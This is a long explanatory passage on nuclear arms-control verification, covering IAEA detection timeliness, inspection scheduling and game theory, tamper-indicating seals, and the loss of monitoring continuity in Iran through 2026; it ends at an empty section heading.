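To estimate conversion times, the agency assumed that a cheating state already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The estimates exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device. According to the glossary, detection time under these assumptions "should correspond approximately" to conversion time. The agency may accept longer detection times where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities.

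If the detection time equals the conversion time, *I* + *A* takes up all the available time, leaving none for *D*. A state that met the IAEA's assumptions could finish its bomb parts by the time the agency raised the alarm. The problem is worse for metal, because the one-month detection goal is at least three times the conversion time. The IAEA's pessimism about the state's preparations partly offsets this, since a state that still had to build a conversion plant would give others more time. However, a verifier could not safely count on that.

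The agency later moved towards a separate plan for each state, based on the routes by which that state could plausibly acquire bomb material. Its 2022 glossary kept the same conversion times but redefined detection time as an estimate of the time *available* to detect a step along such a route. This definition is closer to the inequality above, because a route can include restarting a plant.

The older goals depend on the type of material. For a closed reactor with spent fuel in its pond, they imply checking the fuel every three months. They give no interval for a reactor with no fuel, although the owner could load a new core. The parties to a closure agreement have to work out that interval from how long the plant would take to restart and produce material.

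### Fixed dates or random dates

A verifier with four visits a year can space them evenly, so that no gap exceeds three months, or choose the dates at random. If random visits occur independently at an average rate of four a year, the expected number in any three months is one, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. Over six months, the expected number is two and the chance of at least one rises to 1 − e^(−2), or 86%. About one six-month period in seven would therefore have no visits, which cannot happen when visits are evenly spaced.

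If visits are evenly spaced, the owner of a centrifuge hall like Corrin's knows when the gaps will fall and could run it unseen for two months in each one. Random visits would have a 49% chance of interrupting each two-month run. Random dates suit brief violations like these, while fixed dates suit violations that leave lasting traces, such as rebuilding a reactor.

A compromise is to visit once in every quarter, on a day drawn at random. If the owner had to choose its two months in advance, inspectors would have at least a 56% chance of interrupting the run. But in practice the owner can wait for a visit before starting. If inspectors come in the first week of January, it knows they won't be back before April. Independent visits prevent this, because a visit yesterday does not change the chance of one tomorrow.

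*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) separates its models by whether the operator can observe inspections and adapt to them. An operator can do this when inspectors visit the site, but may not know when a remote instrument is recording.

The IAEA already schedules some inspections at random dates and times, with short notice, to check that declared plants are not doing undeclared work (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2021, *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards*). In *A Model for Randomized Unannounced Inspections at Any Time*, Lu proposed a random inspection scheme that would still meet the IAEA's goals for timeliness and detection probability, possibly with significantly less inspection effort.

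Inspectors also miss violations, so let *p* be the chance that a visit detects one that is present. If visits are random and average four a year, the chance of detection within *t* years is 1 − e^(−4*pt*). Lowering *p* from 100% to 50% reduces the chance of detection within three months from 63% to 39%, and within six months from 86% to 63%. With fixed visits and *p* at 50%, inspectors have a 50% chance of finding a lasting violation at the first visit and a 75% chance of finding it by the second.

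To reach 90%, inspectors would need four such visits within the time that the inequality allows. That is one visit every four and a half months, rather than every 18, for the partly disabled reactor, and one every two and a half months for the reactor that is ready to run. Even these intervals assume that each visit has an independent chance of detection. If a wall hides the same pipe from inspectors on every visit, more visits won't help them find it.

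### Inspection as a game

An owner who intends to cheat will time it around the inspector's habits, and the inspector knows this. Game theorists have studied the problem since Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn wrote about it in 1962 and 1963. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces their interest to the monitoring of Cold War arms control agreements. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats inspection as an extension of an ordinary statistical test, in which the inspector also has limited resources to use strategically.

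Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, generalises Dresher's model, and its smallest case can be solved by hand. There are two quarters, and the inspector has one visit to use. The owner can violate the agreement once. In each quarter the two sides choose at the same time, and a visit always exposes a violation in progress. A successful violation is worth 1 to the owner, exposure costs it 1, and compliance throughout is worth 0. The inspector's payoff is the owner's with the sign reversed. The choices in the first quarter lead to these results for the owner:

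| | Owner complies in the first quarter | Owner violates in the first quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | +1, because the owner can violate safely in the second quarter | −1 |
| Inspector stays away | 0, because the visit is still to come and the owner keeps complying | +1 |

Neither side can settle on a predictable choice. If the owner were certain to comply in the first quarter, the inspector would save the visit for later. Knowing that, the owner would violate at once. The inspector would then do better to visit in the first quarter, and the owner would do better to wait. The only stable outcome is a *mixed equilibrium*, in which both sides choose at random with particular probabilities.

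Let *x* be the probability that the inspector visits in the first quarter. Violating at once gives the owner an average gain of (1 − *x*) − *x* = 1 − 2*x*. Waiting gives it *x*, since it gains only if the inspector has already used the visit. The owner will choose the option with the larger gain, so the inspector minimises that gain by making the two equal, at *x* = 1/3. By the same reasoning, the owner violates in the first quarter with probability 1/3, and its average gain is 1/3. It complies throughout in four cases out of nine, cheats successfully in four, and is caught in one.

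A heavier penalty helps the inspector. If the owner would lose *b* times as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, the inspector visits in the first quarter with probability 1/(*b* + 2), and the owner's average gain is also 1/(*b* + 2). When *b* is 9, both fall to 1/11. The inspector then nearly always keeps the visit in reserve, because the threat of it is usually enough to deter the owner.

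For *n* periods and *m* visits, von Stengel's formula for the owner's average gain from one intended violation is

C(*n* − 1, *m*) / [C(*n*, 0)*b*^*m* + C(*n*, 1)*b*^(*m* − 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)],

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* periods out of *n*. With a penalty of 1 and twelve months to cover, four visits hold the owner's gain to 0.42. Eight visits cut it to 0.04, so doubling the visits reduces the gain about tenfold.

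The inspector normally does not know whether the owner cheated in a month without a visit. Von Stengel proved that the inspector need not know, because the best probability of visiting depends on the number of periods and visits left and on the penalty ratio *b*, but not on how many violations the owner has already committed or still intends. This also holds when later violations are worth more than earlier ones, as when the last theft of material completes a bomb, provided the penalty rises in proportion to what each violation would have brought the owner.

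### Announcing the odds

The model so far assumes that one side's loss is the other's gain, which is doubtful in arms control. *Inspector Leadership* (2009) points out that both sides want to avoid false alarms. The verifier would also rather see compliance than catch a violation. Michael Maschler built this preference into the model in the 1960s and asked what would happen if the inspector announced its strategy beforehand, giving the probability of a visit but not its date.

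Suppose that in the two-quarter game the inspector loses 1/2 if it catches a violation and 1 if it misses one, while the owner's payoffs stay the same. Without an announcement, the owner now violates in the first quarter with probability 2/3, and the inspector loses 2/3 on average. A violation, caught or not, occurs in seven cases out of nine.

Now the inspector publicly commits to visiting in the first quarter with a probability of 1/3, or slightly more. The owner no longer gains by violating at once, so it complies while the visit is still possible. It cheats only if the visit comes in the first quarter, leaving none for the second, which happens one time in three. The inspector's average loss halves to 1/3. The owner still gains 1/3 on average, so the inspector does better without making the owner worse off.

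This works only if the owner believes the inspector's announcement. Once the owner has decided to comply, the inspector would rather not use up a visit, and an owner who suspects this will cheat. Maschler's remedy was a "roulette wheel", a random draw that the owner can check. The two sides could hold such a draw in public each month, with the odds written into the treaty.

The cheating that remains in the example comes from the fixed number of visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* shows that an owner who is told the odds of inspection complies as long as any visits remain and violates as soon as they run out. An agreement could avoid this by promising an average frequency instead of a fixed number, because the owner would never know that the last inspection was over. In *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections*, Krieger and Avenhaus (2018) compare a game that fixes the actual number of inspections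 with one that fixes the expected number, where inspectors in both must detect a violation within a critical time.

These models are more useful for choosing inspection dates than for predicting whether a government will cheat. When the only aim is to catch an owner who is already cheating, the best schedule depends on technical quantities such as detection probabilities. Whether the owner would prefer to comply also depends on *b*, the ratio of the penalty to the gain from cheating, which inspectors do not control. For a single check that detects a violation with probability *d*, complying is better for the owner when *d* exceeds 1/(1 + *b*). A penalty nine times the gain deters cheating if the detection probability is above 10%, while a penalty equal to the gain requires a probability above 50%. If *b* is zero, only certain detection removes the incentive to cheat.

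### Iklé's objection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem before the first inspection games appeared. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. The following January, he published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes Iklé's warning in that article that a violator may expect to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

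Iklé doubted that world opinion would hurt a violator for long, because the public forgets. He thought the injured government might also hold back to protect long-term policies that mattered more to it than one act of cheating. He distinguished two kinds of military response. A *restorative* response puts the injured country where it would have been without the agreement. A cheater who is caught is then no worse off than if it had never signed, so the penalty in the game is close to zero. A *punitive* response goes further, for example through a lasting military build-up, and deters better. But the injured country has to pay for the build-up and risk an arms race, and the violator may doubt that it will do so.

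One reply is that governments now have more ways to respond to violations than Iklé foresaw. According to Roberts, the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures by 2001, many with their own bodies for handling disputes. The UN Security Council had become the final authority on violations of the main treaties. In 1992 its five permanent members declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to peace, which signalled that they might use force. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated the 1994 freeze for the United States, said sanctions played an important part in moving North Korea towards a deal.

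Roberts nevertheless concluded that the underlying problem had hardly changed. He found few cases in which outsiders had restored compliance without a change of regime. Security Council members at first backed inspections and sanctions in Iraq, then divided as some put trade first. States showed little interest in punishing violations that did not threaten them. Many also distrusted American evidence, or found it easier to dispute than to act on. Such disputes lengthen *D* in the inequality even after inspectors have done their job.

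Another reply is that a restorative response is still worth having if it comes in time, because it can keep an attempt from succeeding even if it doesn't deter one. Detecting a restart early also gives governments more options. The inequality requires only that the response can stop the attempt in time, not that it leaves the owner worse off for having tried.

Events at Yongbyon support both Iklé and his critics. Inspectors were on site when North Korea ended the freeze in December 2002, so *I* and *A* were practically zero, and more frequent visits could not have added to the warning. Yet if North Korea's own account is true, no response during the six months of warning stopped it from reprocessing the stored fuel.

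Foreign staff also saw the partial reversal of September 2008 as it happened. It ended within weeks, but through a bargain in which the US removed North Korea from its terrorism list, a step North Korea thought it was already owed. Another government could have concluded that a visible, partial restart was a good way to get concessions it believed it was owed.

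## Seals and what an intact seal proves

The inspectors who watched North Korea reopen its plants in 2002 and 2008 were living at the site. A verifier whose inspectors come twice a year needs a device that will show them what someone did between visits, and the simplest is a seal.

A seal only shows that someone has opened or moved an item. Ordinary pliers will cut the wire of the IAEA's traditional seal, which is not a defect because the cut wire is the evidence of opening. A lock delays an intruder, but it may look the same after someone with a key has opened and closed it. A tag identifies an item, as a serial number does, and stays readable whether or not anyone has opened the item. An alarm reports an opening as it happens, provided that someone is listening. Real devices combine these functions. Every IAEA seal has its own identity, so it is also a tag, and an electronic seal that transmits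 its data comes close to being an alarm.

### Three premises

If nobody has tampered with a seal, the IAEA explains, the inspector knows that the material or equipment behind it is still intact. That conclusion depends on more than the seal. Suppose that inspectors close a storeroom at Corrin, the hypothetical enrichment plant, on 1 March. It holds 40 cylinders of uranium gas, and they loop a seal through the door handles. On 1 September the seal looks untouched. To conclude that all 40 cylinders are still inside, the inspectors need three premises:

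- the seal on the door is the one they attached in March;
- nobody has opened it and closed it again;
- nothing could leave the storeroom except through that door.

Suppose the storeroom has a loading hatch at the back that the inspectors missed. The first two premises are still true, but the owner could have taken every cylinder out through the hatch. The seal proves only that nobody used the door, so the inspectors can't conclude from it that the cylinders are still inside.

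They could seal the hatch as well, or put a seal on the valve of each cylinder. With the valves sealed, they would depend only on the steel of the cylinders, which is easier to examine than the walls of the building. Safeguards specialists call such walls and vessels *containment*. In the standard definition, which the reactor company GE Vernova repeats in its safeguards document, seals or surveillance usually assure that the containment remains intact.

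The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a "laser curtain" that detects anyone entering a defined storage area, so inspectors don't have to seal every cask inside it. By the end of 2024, the agency had installed it at five facilities in four states.

Inspectors can also seal equipment. A seal on the valve that feeds gas into Corrin's centrifuges could support the claim that the plant was idle all summer, which two visits alone cannot establish. But this works only if gas cannot be fed into the machines anywhere else. A centrifuge hall has many pipes, and the owner's engineers know them better than the inspectors do. Checking for other feed points therefore requires knowledge of the plant more than of seals.

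The chance that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the chances that each of the three premises is false. If the verifier puts those chances at 1% for the first premise, 2% for the second and 10% for the third, the limit is 13%. A better seal that halved the first two would lower the limit only to 11.5%. A thorough search for hatches that cut the third to 1% would lower it to 4%.

Even if all three premises hold, a seal only preserves what inspectors established when they attached it. If they miscounted the cylinders in March, the count will still be wrong in September, even if the seal is intact.

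### How the main types work

The IAEA has used the *metal cap seal* since the 1960s. An inspector passes a stranded wire around the item, brings the wire's ends together in a brass and copper base, and snaps a double copper cap onto the base. Both parts have unique markings on the inside. Heidi Smartt, a seal researcher interviewed by Nuclear Engineering International, says staff make these markings by scratching the inner surface and adding solder, then photograph them before the seal is used. At the next visit the inspector examines the wire and whatever it encloses, cuts the wire, and takes the seal back to Vienna, where staff compare the markings with the photograph.

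The result for a metal cap seal therefore comes after the inspector has left the site. In the inequality for timely detection, *A* is the time between the visit and a finding, and it includes taking the seal to the laboratory and examining it there.

The *COBRA seal* has a cable of many optical fibres instead of a wire. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, so light passing through the cable comes out in a pattern particular to that seal. Inspectors can check the pattern on site.

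An *electronic seal* suits a door that the operator has a legitimate reason to open. The IAEA's established model, the Electronic Optical Sealing System, sends pulses of light through a fibre loop and logs the time whenever someone opens or closes the loop. Inspectors can then compare the log with the openings the operator declared. This lets them conclude that the door opened only at the recorded times, rather than that it never opened.

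The agency is replacing both its most common passive seal and its electronic one. The *Field Verifiable Passive Seal* is gradually replacing the metal cap. Inspectors photograph the new seal at installation and check it on later visits with a handheld device. In *The Process of Developing a New Passive Seal for Safeguards Use*, Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021) expect field checks to make inspectors' work more timely. For the partly disabled reactor in the earlier example, cutting *A* from one month to zero would extend the longest safe interval between visits from 18 months to 19.

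The Active Universal Asymmetric Seal has started to replace the electronic model. The IAEA had deployed it at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025 and finished designing a wireless version in 2024.

In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals on nuclear material, critical equipment and its own instruments. It carried out 3,136 field verifications that year, so the average was about eight seals per verification. The IAEA reported a total of 25,600 seals for 2022. The total for 2021 was about 27,900, of which the IAEA counted more than 17,000 as passive seals. The seal totals count checks and don't give the number of seals in place at any one time, because inspectors replace single-use seals after removing them.

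The IAEA puts the availability of its electronic seals, digital cameras and other unattended systems above 99.9%, calculated from the share of uses without a system failure. Broken equipment therefore rarely causes gaps in monitoring. The figure does not measure how often a deliberate opening would go undetected.

### Identity, custody and trust

The first premise, that the seal is the original one, depends on two kinds of record. One is the seal's unique marking or pattern, which must be easy to recognise and very hard to reproduce. The other is the *chain of custody*, the record of who held the seal, where and when.

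The chain of custody for a metal cap seal begins when IAEA staff number the seal and record its markings, before they issue it to an inspector. The inspector records where it is attached. After removal, the inspection team takes it back to headquarters, and a laboratory screens it for radiation. Any gap in this chain weakens the first premise, even if nothing happened to the seal in that time. The reference photographs need equal protection, because comparing the seal with an altered photograph would give an unreliable result.

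The inspected state may fear that a device in a sensitive building collects more information than the agreement allows, or that the device is unsafe near nuclear material. A seal that fails in cold weather could also lead to a false accusation. The state usually has a legal say in the use of seals. ESARDA's *Containment and Surveillance* (2008) explains that, under the agreement between the IAEA and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), the IAEA may attach its seals only where the parties have agreed to this in the detailed arrangements.

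The choice of seal can depend on whether the host trusts the test results. The US laboratory PNNL tested the COBRA seal, a metal cup seal, a mechanical seal and a tamper-evident tape for possible use at Mayak, a Russian store for fissile material. The tests, all done in the United States, measured how well the devices withstood environmental conditions. PNNL acknowledged that the Russian bodies responsible for the store would have to accept the results before a device could be chosen, and that they could ask for further tests.

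A state that can examine a seal's design has less reason to fear hidden functions, but the verifier must then be sure that knowing the design doesn't help anyone forge a record. Asymmetric cryptography, which the name of the IAEA's new electronic seal presumably refers to, can meet both needs. The seal signs each entry in its log with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one. Both sides can therefore read the same log, and neither can forge an entry as long as the secret key stays secret.

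### How far to rely on the seal

Roger Johnston led a team that looked for weaknesses in seals, first at Los Alamos and later at Argonne National Laboratory (*Argonne Vulnerability Assessment Team*, 2012). The Los Alamos work began with *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, which covered 79 types, some in use for nuclear safeguards. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) covered another 198. Overall, the team concluded that seals are much less reliable than their users tend to assume, although minor, inexpensive changes could improve many of them.

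This weakens the second premise, that nobody opened the seal and closed it again. The usual reply is that a verifier should never rely on the seal alone. The seal itself matters less than how carefully inspectors examine it, how often they replace it, and what other evidence they collect. Regular replacement gives an owner less time to study any one seal. The IAEA also uses dual systems, which combine two measures that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. It approved one for a dry storage facility in Brazil in the year to June 2025.

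Corrin's storeroom shows how strong the second layer can be. Suppose the owner has emptied 8 of the 40 cylinders and the inspectors notice nothing wrong with the seals. If they measure the contents of 10 cylinders chosen at random, they have a 92% chance of picking at least one empty one. If examining the seals would have a separate 50% chance of revealing the theft, the two checks together have a 96% chance of detecting it. The seals add little to the chance of detection here, and their main benefit is to let inspectors measure 10 cylinders instead of all 40.

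The reply is weaker for equipment. Inspectors who visit in September can still see that a cylinder was emptied in May, but a centrifuge that ran in May will look much the same as one that did not. If the seal on the feed valve fails to record the opening, measuring the stopped machines will not show that they ran. The inspectors would need a second record made at the time, such as camera footage or power data, or some lasting trace of the work, such as missing feed material. So the Los Alamos findings matter most for the claim that a plant has been idle since the last visit.

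### Iran's suspension, 2003 to 2006

In Iran, IAEA seals marked the limits of a political bargain. After inspectors uncovered years of undeclared nuclear work, Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany in October 2003 to suspend uranium enrichment, and the suspension began that November. Iran also voluntarily applied an additional protocol from December 2003 to February 2006, according to the IAEA (2025).

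The two sides soon disagreed about what the suspension covered, particularly whether Iran could keep making centrifuge parts. In June 2004 Iran announced that it would resume this work and told the IAEA which seals it would remove. A second agreement, reached in Paris in November 2004, extended the suspension to conversion, the process that turns uranium ore concentrate into the gas that centrifuges need. Under its terms, the suspension was a voluntary measure to build confidence and not a legal obligation.

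Iran ended its suspension of uranium conversion at Isfahan in stages. On 1 August 2005 it gave notice that it would restart conversion. A week later it fed uranium ore concentrate into the first part of the process line, leaving the seals on the other parts in place. An inspector who had checked only those seals that day would have found them intact, although the plant was already running. On 10 August, after the IAEA had set up cameras, Iranian staff removed the remaining seals in front of inspectors.

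Enrichment followed the same pattern. On 3 January 2006 Iran told the IAEA that it would resume enrichment research, and on 10 and 11 January Iranian staff removed seals at Natanz and two other sites while inspectors watched. The IAEA did not need laboratory tests to find out whether the seals were genuine or had been opened. By removing them openly, Iran announced that it no longer accepted the bargain, and it did so before it started enriching uranium again.

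Governments therefore had the earliest warning a seal can give. On 4 February the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council. In April Iran announced that it had enriched uranium to about 3.5% with a chain of 164 centrifuges. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on 23 December, more than eleven months after Iran removed the seals.

That delay was less dangerous than it sounds, because 164 centrifuges of that type would have needed more than a decade to make one significant quantity. But Iran kept adding machines. By November 2007 it had installed about 3,000 at Natanz, enough in theory to make that amount in roughly a year. If the owner can expand the plant, a verifier who calculates *P* from the equipment present on the day of the restart will overestimate how long governments have to respond.

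### If owners usually remove seals openly

North Korea also ended its commitments openly, cutting its seals in front of inspectors in 2002 and asking the IAEA to remove others in 2008. The known cases can't establish that states rarely open seals in secret, because a secret opening that succeeded would not be among them. It is also unclear how much the seals contributed to the openness. An owner with inspectors nearby can hardly hide the restart of a large declared plant, with or without seals, and one that wants secrecy has good reason to build elsewhere. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant in secret and declared it only in September 2009.

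Still, if an owner is most likely to end the arrangement by removing seals openly, money spent on making seals harder to open secretly brings less benefit than the laboratory findings suggest, provided that secret opening stays risky enough to deter the owner. The position of the seals matters more. The partly disabled reactor, for example, takes nine months to restart and another sixteen to produce the first significant quantity. Governments get 25 months of warning if the owner has to remove a seal before starting repairs, but only 16 if the only seal is on a switch that the owner needs on the last day of repairs.

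The agreement can also specify what happens when a seal comes off. It could require notice, let inspectors measure everything behind the seal one last time, and let them install other instruments before it is removed, as the IAEA did at Isfahan. Governments could agree in advance how to respond, which would shorten *D*, the time that Iran's case suggests is hardest to control.

An owner that is leaving an agreement may ignore its rules for withdrawal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, but in January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. Its staff had cut the seals at Yongbyon less than three weeks before the announcement.

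## Cameras, sensors and continuity of knowledge in Iran

Seals suit things that should stay where they are. They are little help in a workshop that the owner may keep using, or in an enrichment plant where gas flows every day, because the owner would have a good reason to break them daily. A verifier needs recording instruments to learn what happened in such places between visits.

The aim is *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record that lets a verifier rely on an earlier measurement without repeating it. For example, the operator of Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr expects to move used fuel into a new dry store in 2027. In October 2026 inspectors were preparing to verify the fuel before the move, according to the Persian text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026). Inspectors can check fuel in a pond fairly easily, but can hardly measure it through the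 wall of a storage cask. If they verify the fuel first and then keep an unbroken record of each cask, they don't have to reopen the casks. If the record has a gap, they may have to unload casks to find out whether the fuel is still there.

Such a record starts from a *baseline*, a verified description of material and equipment that inspectors compare later changes against. The instruments must cover every route by which material could leave, and the verifier must be able to tell that the data is genuine. Interruptions are tolerable if they are too short for a violation to take place, such as a ten-minute power cut when emptying a cask takes two days.

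### How the instruments work

A surveillance camera takes still pictures at intervals shorter than the quickest forbidden act. If moving a cask takes an hour, a camera that takes a picture every ten minutes will record the move about six times. At that rate it takes about 13,000 pictures in three months, nearly all identical, so reviewers use software to find those in which something changed.

Cameras are poor at showing whether a centrifuge is running, because the rotor spins inside a casing. At Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, the IAEA therefore fitted an *online enrichment monitor* to the pipes that carry uranium gas. A detector outside the pipe counts gamma rays of an energy characteristic of uranium-235. Other sensors measure the gas's pressure and temperature, which together indicate how much uranium of all kinds the pipe contains. The share of uranium-235 is then

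*k* × *C* × *T* / *p*,

where *C* is the count rate, *T* the absolute temperature, *p* the pressure, and *k* a constant that technicians find by calibrating the device on that pipe. If the count rate doubles while temperature and pressure stay the same, the share of uranium-235 has doubled. In a plant that should be idle, the pressure alone is informative, since an empty pipe has almost none. But the monitor reveals nothing about a pipe that does not have one.

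Data from such devices is of little use if the owner can edit it. A camera can sign each picture, along with its time and number, as an electronic seal signs its log. Inspectors can then detect an altered picture because it fails the signature check, and a deleted one because its number is missing. However, the signature proves only that the camera took the picture. If someone held a photograph of an empty hall in front of the lens, the camera would still sign the resulting images, which is one reason to have a second camera watch the first.

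How soon the data reaches inspectors matters as much as whether it is genuine. Live transmission brings *I*, the interval between looks, close to zero, while quarterly collection makes it three months, however often the cameras take pictures. A three-month interval is by itself too long to meet the IAEA's one-month detection goal for high enriched uranium.

If relations break down, the owner can also withhold or destroy data stored on site, but not images already sent to the IAEA in Vienna. Owners have reason to object to live transmission, since it may reveal who works in a sensitive building and when. One compromise is to transmit only a signal that the instrument is working. The verifier then learns at once if a camera has stopped working, but not what happened in front of it.

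### What a gap leaves behind

If a plant can make 6 kg of plutonium a year and nobody can observe it for 18 months, it may have made anywhere from 0 to 9 kg by the time inspectors return.

Inspectors can still measure the old stock. If the store held 20 kg before the gap and holds the same 20 kg now, none of it has gone missing. But weighing the store will not reveal whether new material has left the site. If the owner declares that it made 4 kg and presents all 4 kg for inspection, the range for undeclared production narrows to between 0 and 5 kg.

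Switching the cameras back on keeps that range from growing but does not shrink it, so the range affects every later inspection. An owner with 9 kg hidden already has more than one significant quantity (8 kg), so the production time *P* is zero and no schedule of visits can be timely. A smaller hidden stock shortens the safe interval between visits, as in the earlier reactor example.

Calculating the upper limit also requires knowing the plant's capacity. If the owner could have doubled that capacity halfway through the gap, the limit rises from 9 kg to 13.5 kg. Other evidence can lower the limit. A reactor cannot make plutonium without irradiating fuel, so if inspectors can account for every fuel rod and find that none has been in the reactor since their last visit, the limit drops to zero. The graphite and the waste tanks at Yongbyon held similar evidence.

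### Recordings that nobody could see, 2021 and 2022

In 2015 Iran and six world powers concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which limited Iran's enrichment and let the IAEA monitor more than ordinary safeguards allow. The IAEA used cameras to monitor the workshops where Iran made rotor tubes (the spinning cylinders in centrifuges) and bellows (the flexible joints between sections of tube). A country cannot run more centrifuges than it has rotors for, even at an undeclared plant.

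The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring on 23 February 2021 but agreed to a temporary compromise, which the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes. The instruments kept recording, and inspectors serviced them every three months. The data stayed in Iran under IAEA seal, and the agency would recover it only if Iran returned to the agreement.

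The compromise was meant to preserve a record that inspectors could review later, so that they would not have to reconstruct a baseline. It was useless for timely detection. If Iran had doubled its output of rotors in March 2021, the cameras could have filmed the increase without the IAEA learning of it at the time.

The monitoring arrangement had been running for about four months when, in June 2021, an incident at a workshop in Karaj damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data. Iran did not let the IAEA install replacement cameras until December, and the agency could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime. Storing data on site makes such an incident worse, because damage to a camera can also destroy the images it has already recorded.

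The agency concluded that it could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge about rotor and bellows production. It could still check whether Iran's eventual figures were consistent with the surviving recordings, but this is a weaker test. If the recordings showed 800 rotors, they would be consistent with a declaration of 1,000, because Iran could have made the other 200 during the gap. But the recordings might also be consistent with a true total of 1,500.

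By June 2022 the IAEA had 27 cameras in Iran for monitoring the 2015 agreement. On 8 June Iran told the agency that these cameras, the enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at the Khondab heavy water plant would have to be removed. The next day, inspectors took down the cameras at a research centre in Tehran and two workshops in Esfahan, and stored them at those sites under seal with their recordings.

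The IAEA estimated that if it could reinstall the monitoring equipment within three to four weeks, and the old recordings stayed sealed, it might still be able to judge whether Iran's declarations were consistent. After that, it would need "significantly more stringent safeguards measures". Iran did not return to the agreement within those weeks. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by June 2026 the agency could give no information about how many centrifuges Iran had.

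### The uranium record breaks

The record of Iran's uranium lasted four years longer, because ordinary safeguards still applied to it. Inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost daily until June 2025, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). The resulting baseline is good, because inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% that the agency attributes to Iran on 13 June 2025. The agency estimated the remaining 8 kg, partly from the plants' past operating records.

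Israel began its attacks on 13 June, and the IAEA stopped its inspections. The same day, Iran's foreign minister wrote to the agency that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi, the IAEA's director general, replied that Iran must declare any transfer of material out of a safeguarded facility. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which recounts the exchange, records no declaration of a transfer. By the end of June the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for safety reasons, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with it.

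On 30 July the IAEA reminded Iran that checks on its high enriched uranium were overdue. In November 2025 the agency said it had lost continuity of knowledge over the declared material at the bombed sites.

Much of the 60% uranium may be in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. *Kho uranium làm giàu cao của Iran ở đâu* (CafeF, 2026) relays an Associated Press report that satellite images showed a truck taking 18 blue containers into a tunnel there on 9 June 2025, four days before the attacks. The IAEA suspects that the containers held highly enriched uranium and puts the amount of 60% material in the tunnels at more than 200 kg. Grossi could not confirm that the material was still there or that the agency's seals were intact.

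A camera stops recording when the power fails or its memory fills up, but a passive seal needs neither power nor servicing. If inspectors one day find the containers with genuine, unopened seals, they may recover part of the record they now count as lost.

The IAEA has no earlier knowledge to recover at the Isfahan enrichment plant, which Iran declared but no inspector has ever entered. The agency knew how many centrifuges were installed at Natanz and Fordow before the bombing, but it has no such figure for Isfahan, so it cannot put an upper limit on what the plant might have made. In February 2026 it offered to start by examining only the design documents, at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation if Iran preferred. That would have given it a capacity figure without sending anyone to the site. Iran replied only that the plant had come under military attack, which the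 IAEA could not confirm.

### From Cairo to the Security Council

On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspectors to return to all declared sites. Iran promised a report on the bombed facilities and their material. Over the next two months inspectors visited Bushehr and four undamaged facilities in Tehran, but none of the bombed ones. On 20 November the IAEA's board adopted a resolution asking for regular accounts of Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

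The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a war that had not formally ended by early December. The IAEA stopped its work again and returned only to Bushehr, in June. On 17 June the presidents of the United States and Iran signed a memorandum under which a final agreement would decide what to do with the enriched uranium, for instance diluting it on site under IAEA supervision. According to Tabnak's text of the November report, Donald Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

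On 9 September, 23 members of the 35-member board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Iran rejected the resolution, which also endorsed a diplomatic settlement, as political and unlawful. The referral was the first of its kind in 20 years, according to Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The previous one followed Iran's removal of the seals at Natanz in January 2006.

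The agency's next report, dated 13 November, contained no new measurements. The agency had lost continuity of knowledge over the high enriched uranium more than a year earlier. It was also "increasingly concerned" about the uninspected plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Grossi proposed a return to normal safeguards through "incremental steps", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

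Iran had already answered in a letter of 3 November that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of attack. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also affirmed a "firm commitment" to resume full safeguards once conditions allowed. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, made inspections conditional on the IAEA condemning the attacks. On 1 December Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement, according to CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*.

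### "Cannot verify" and "has diverted"

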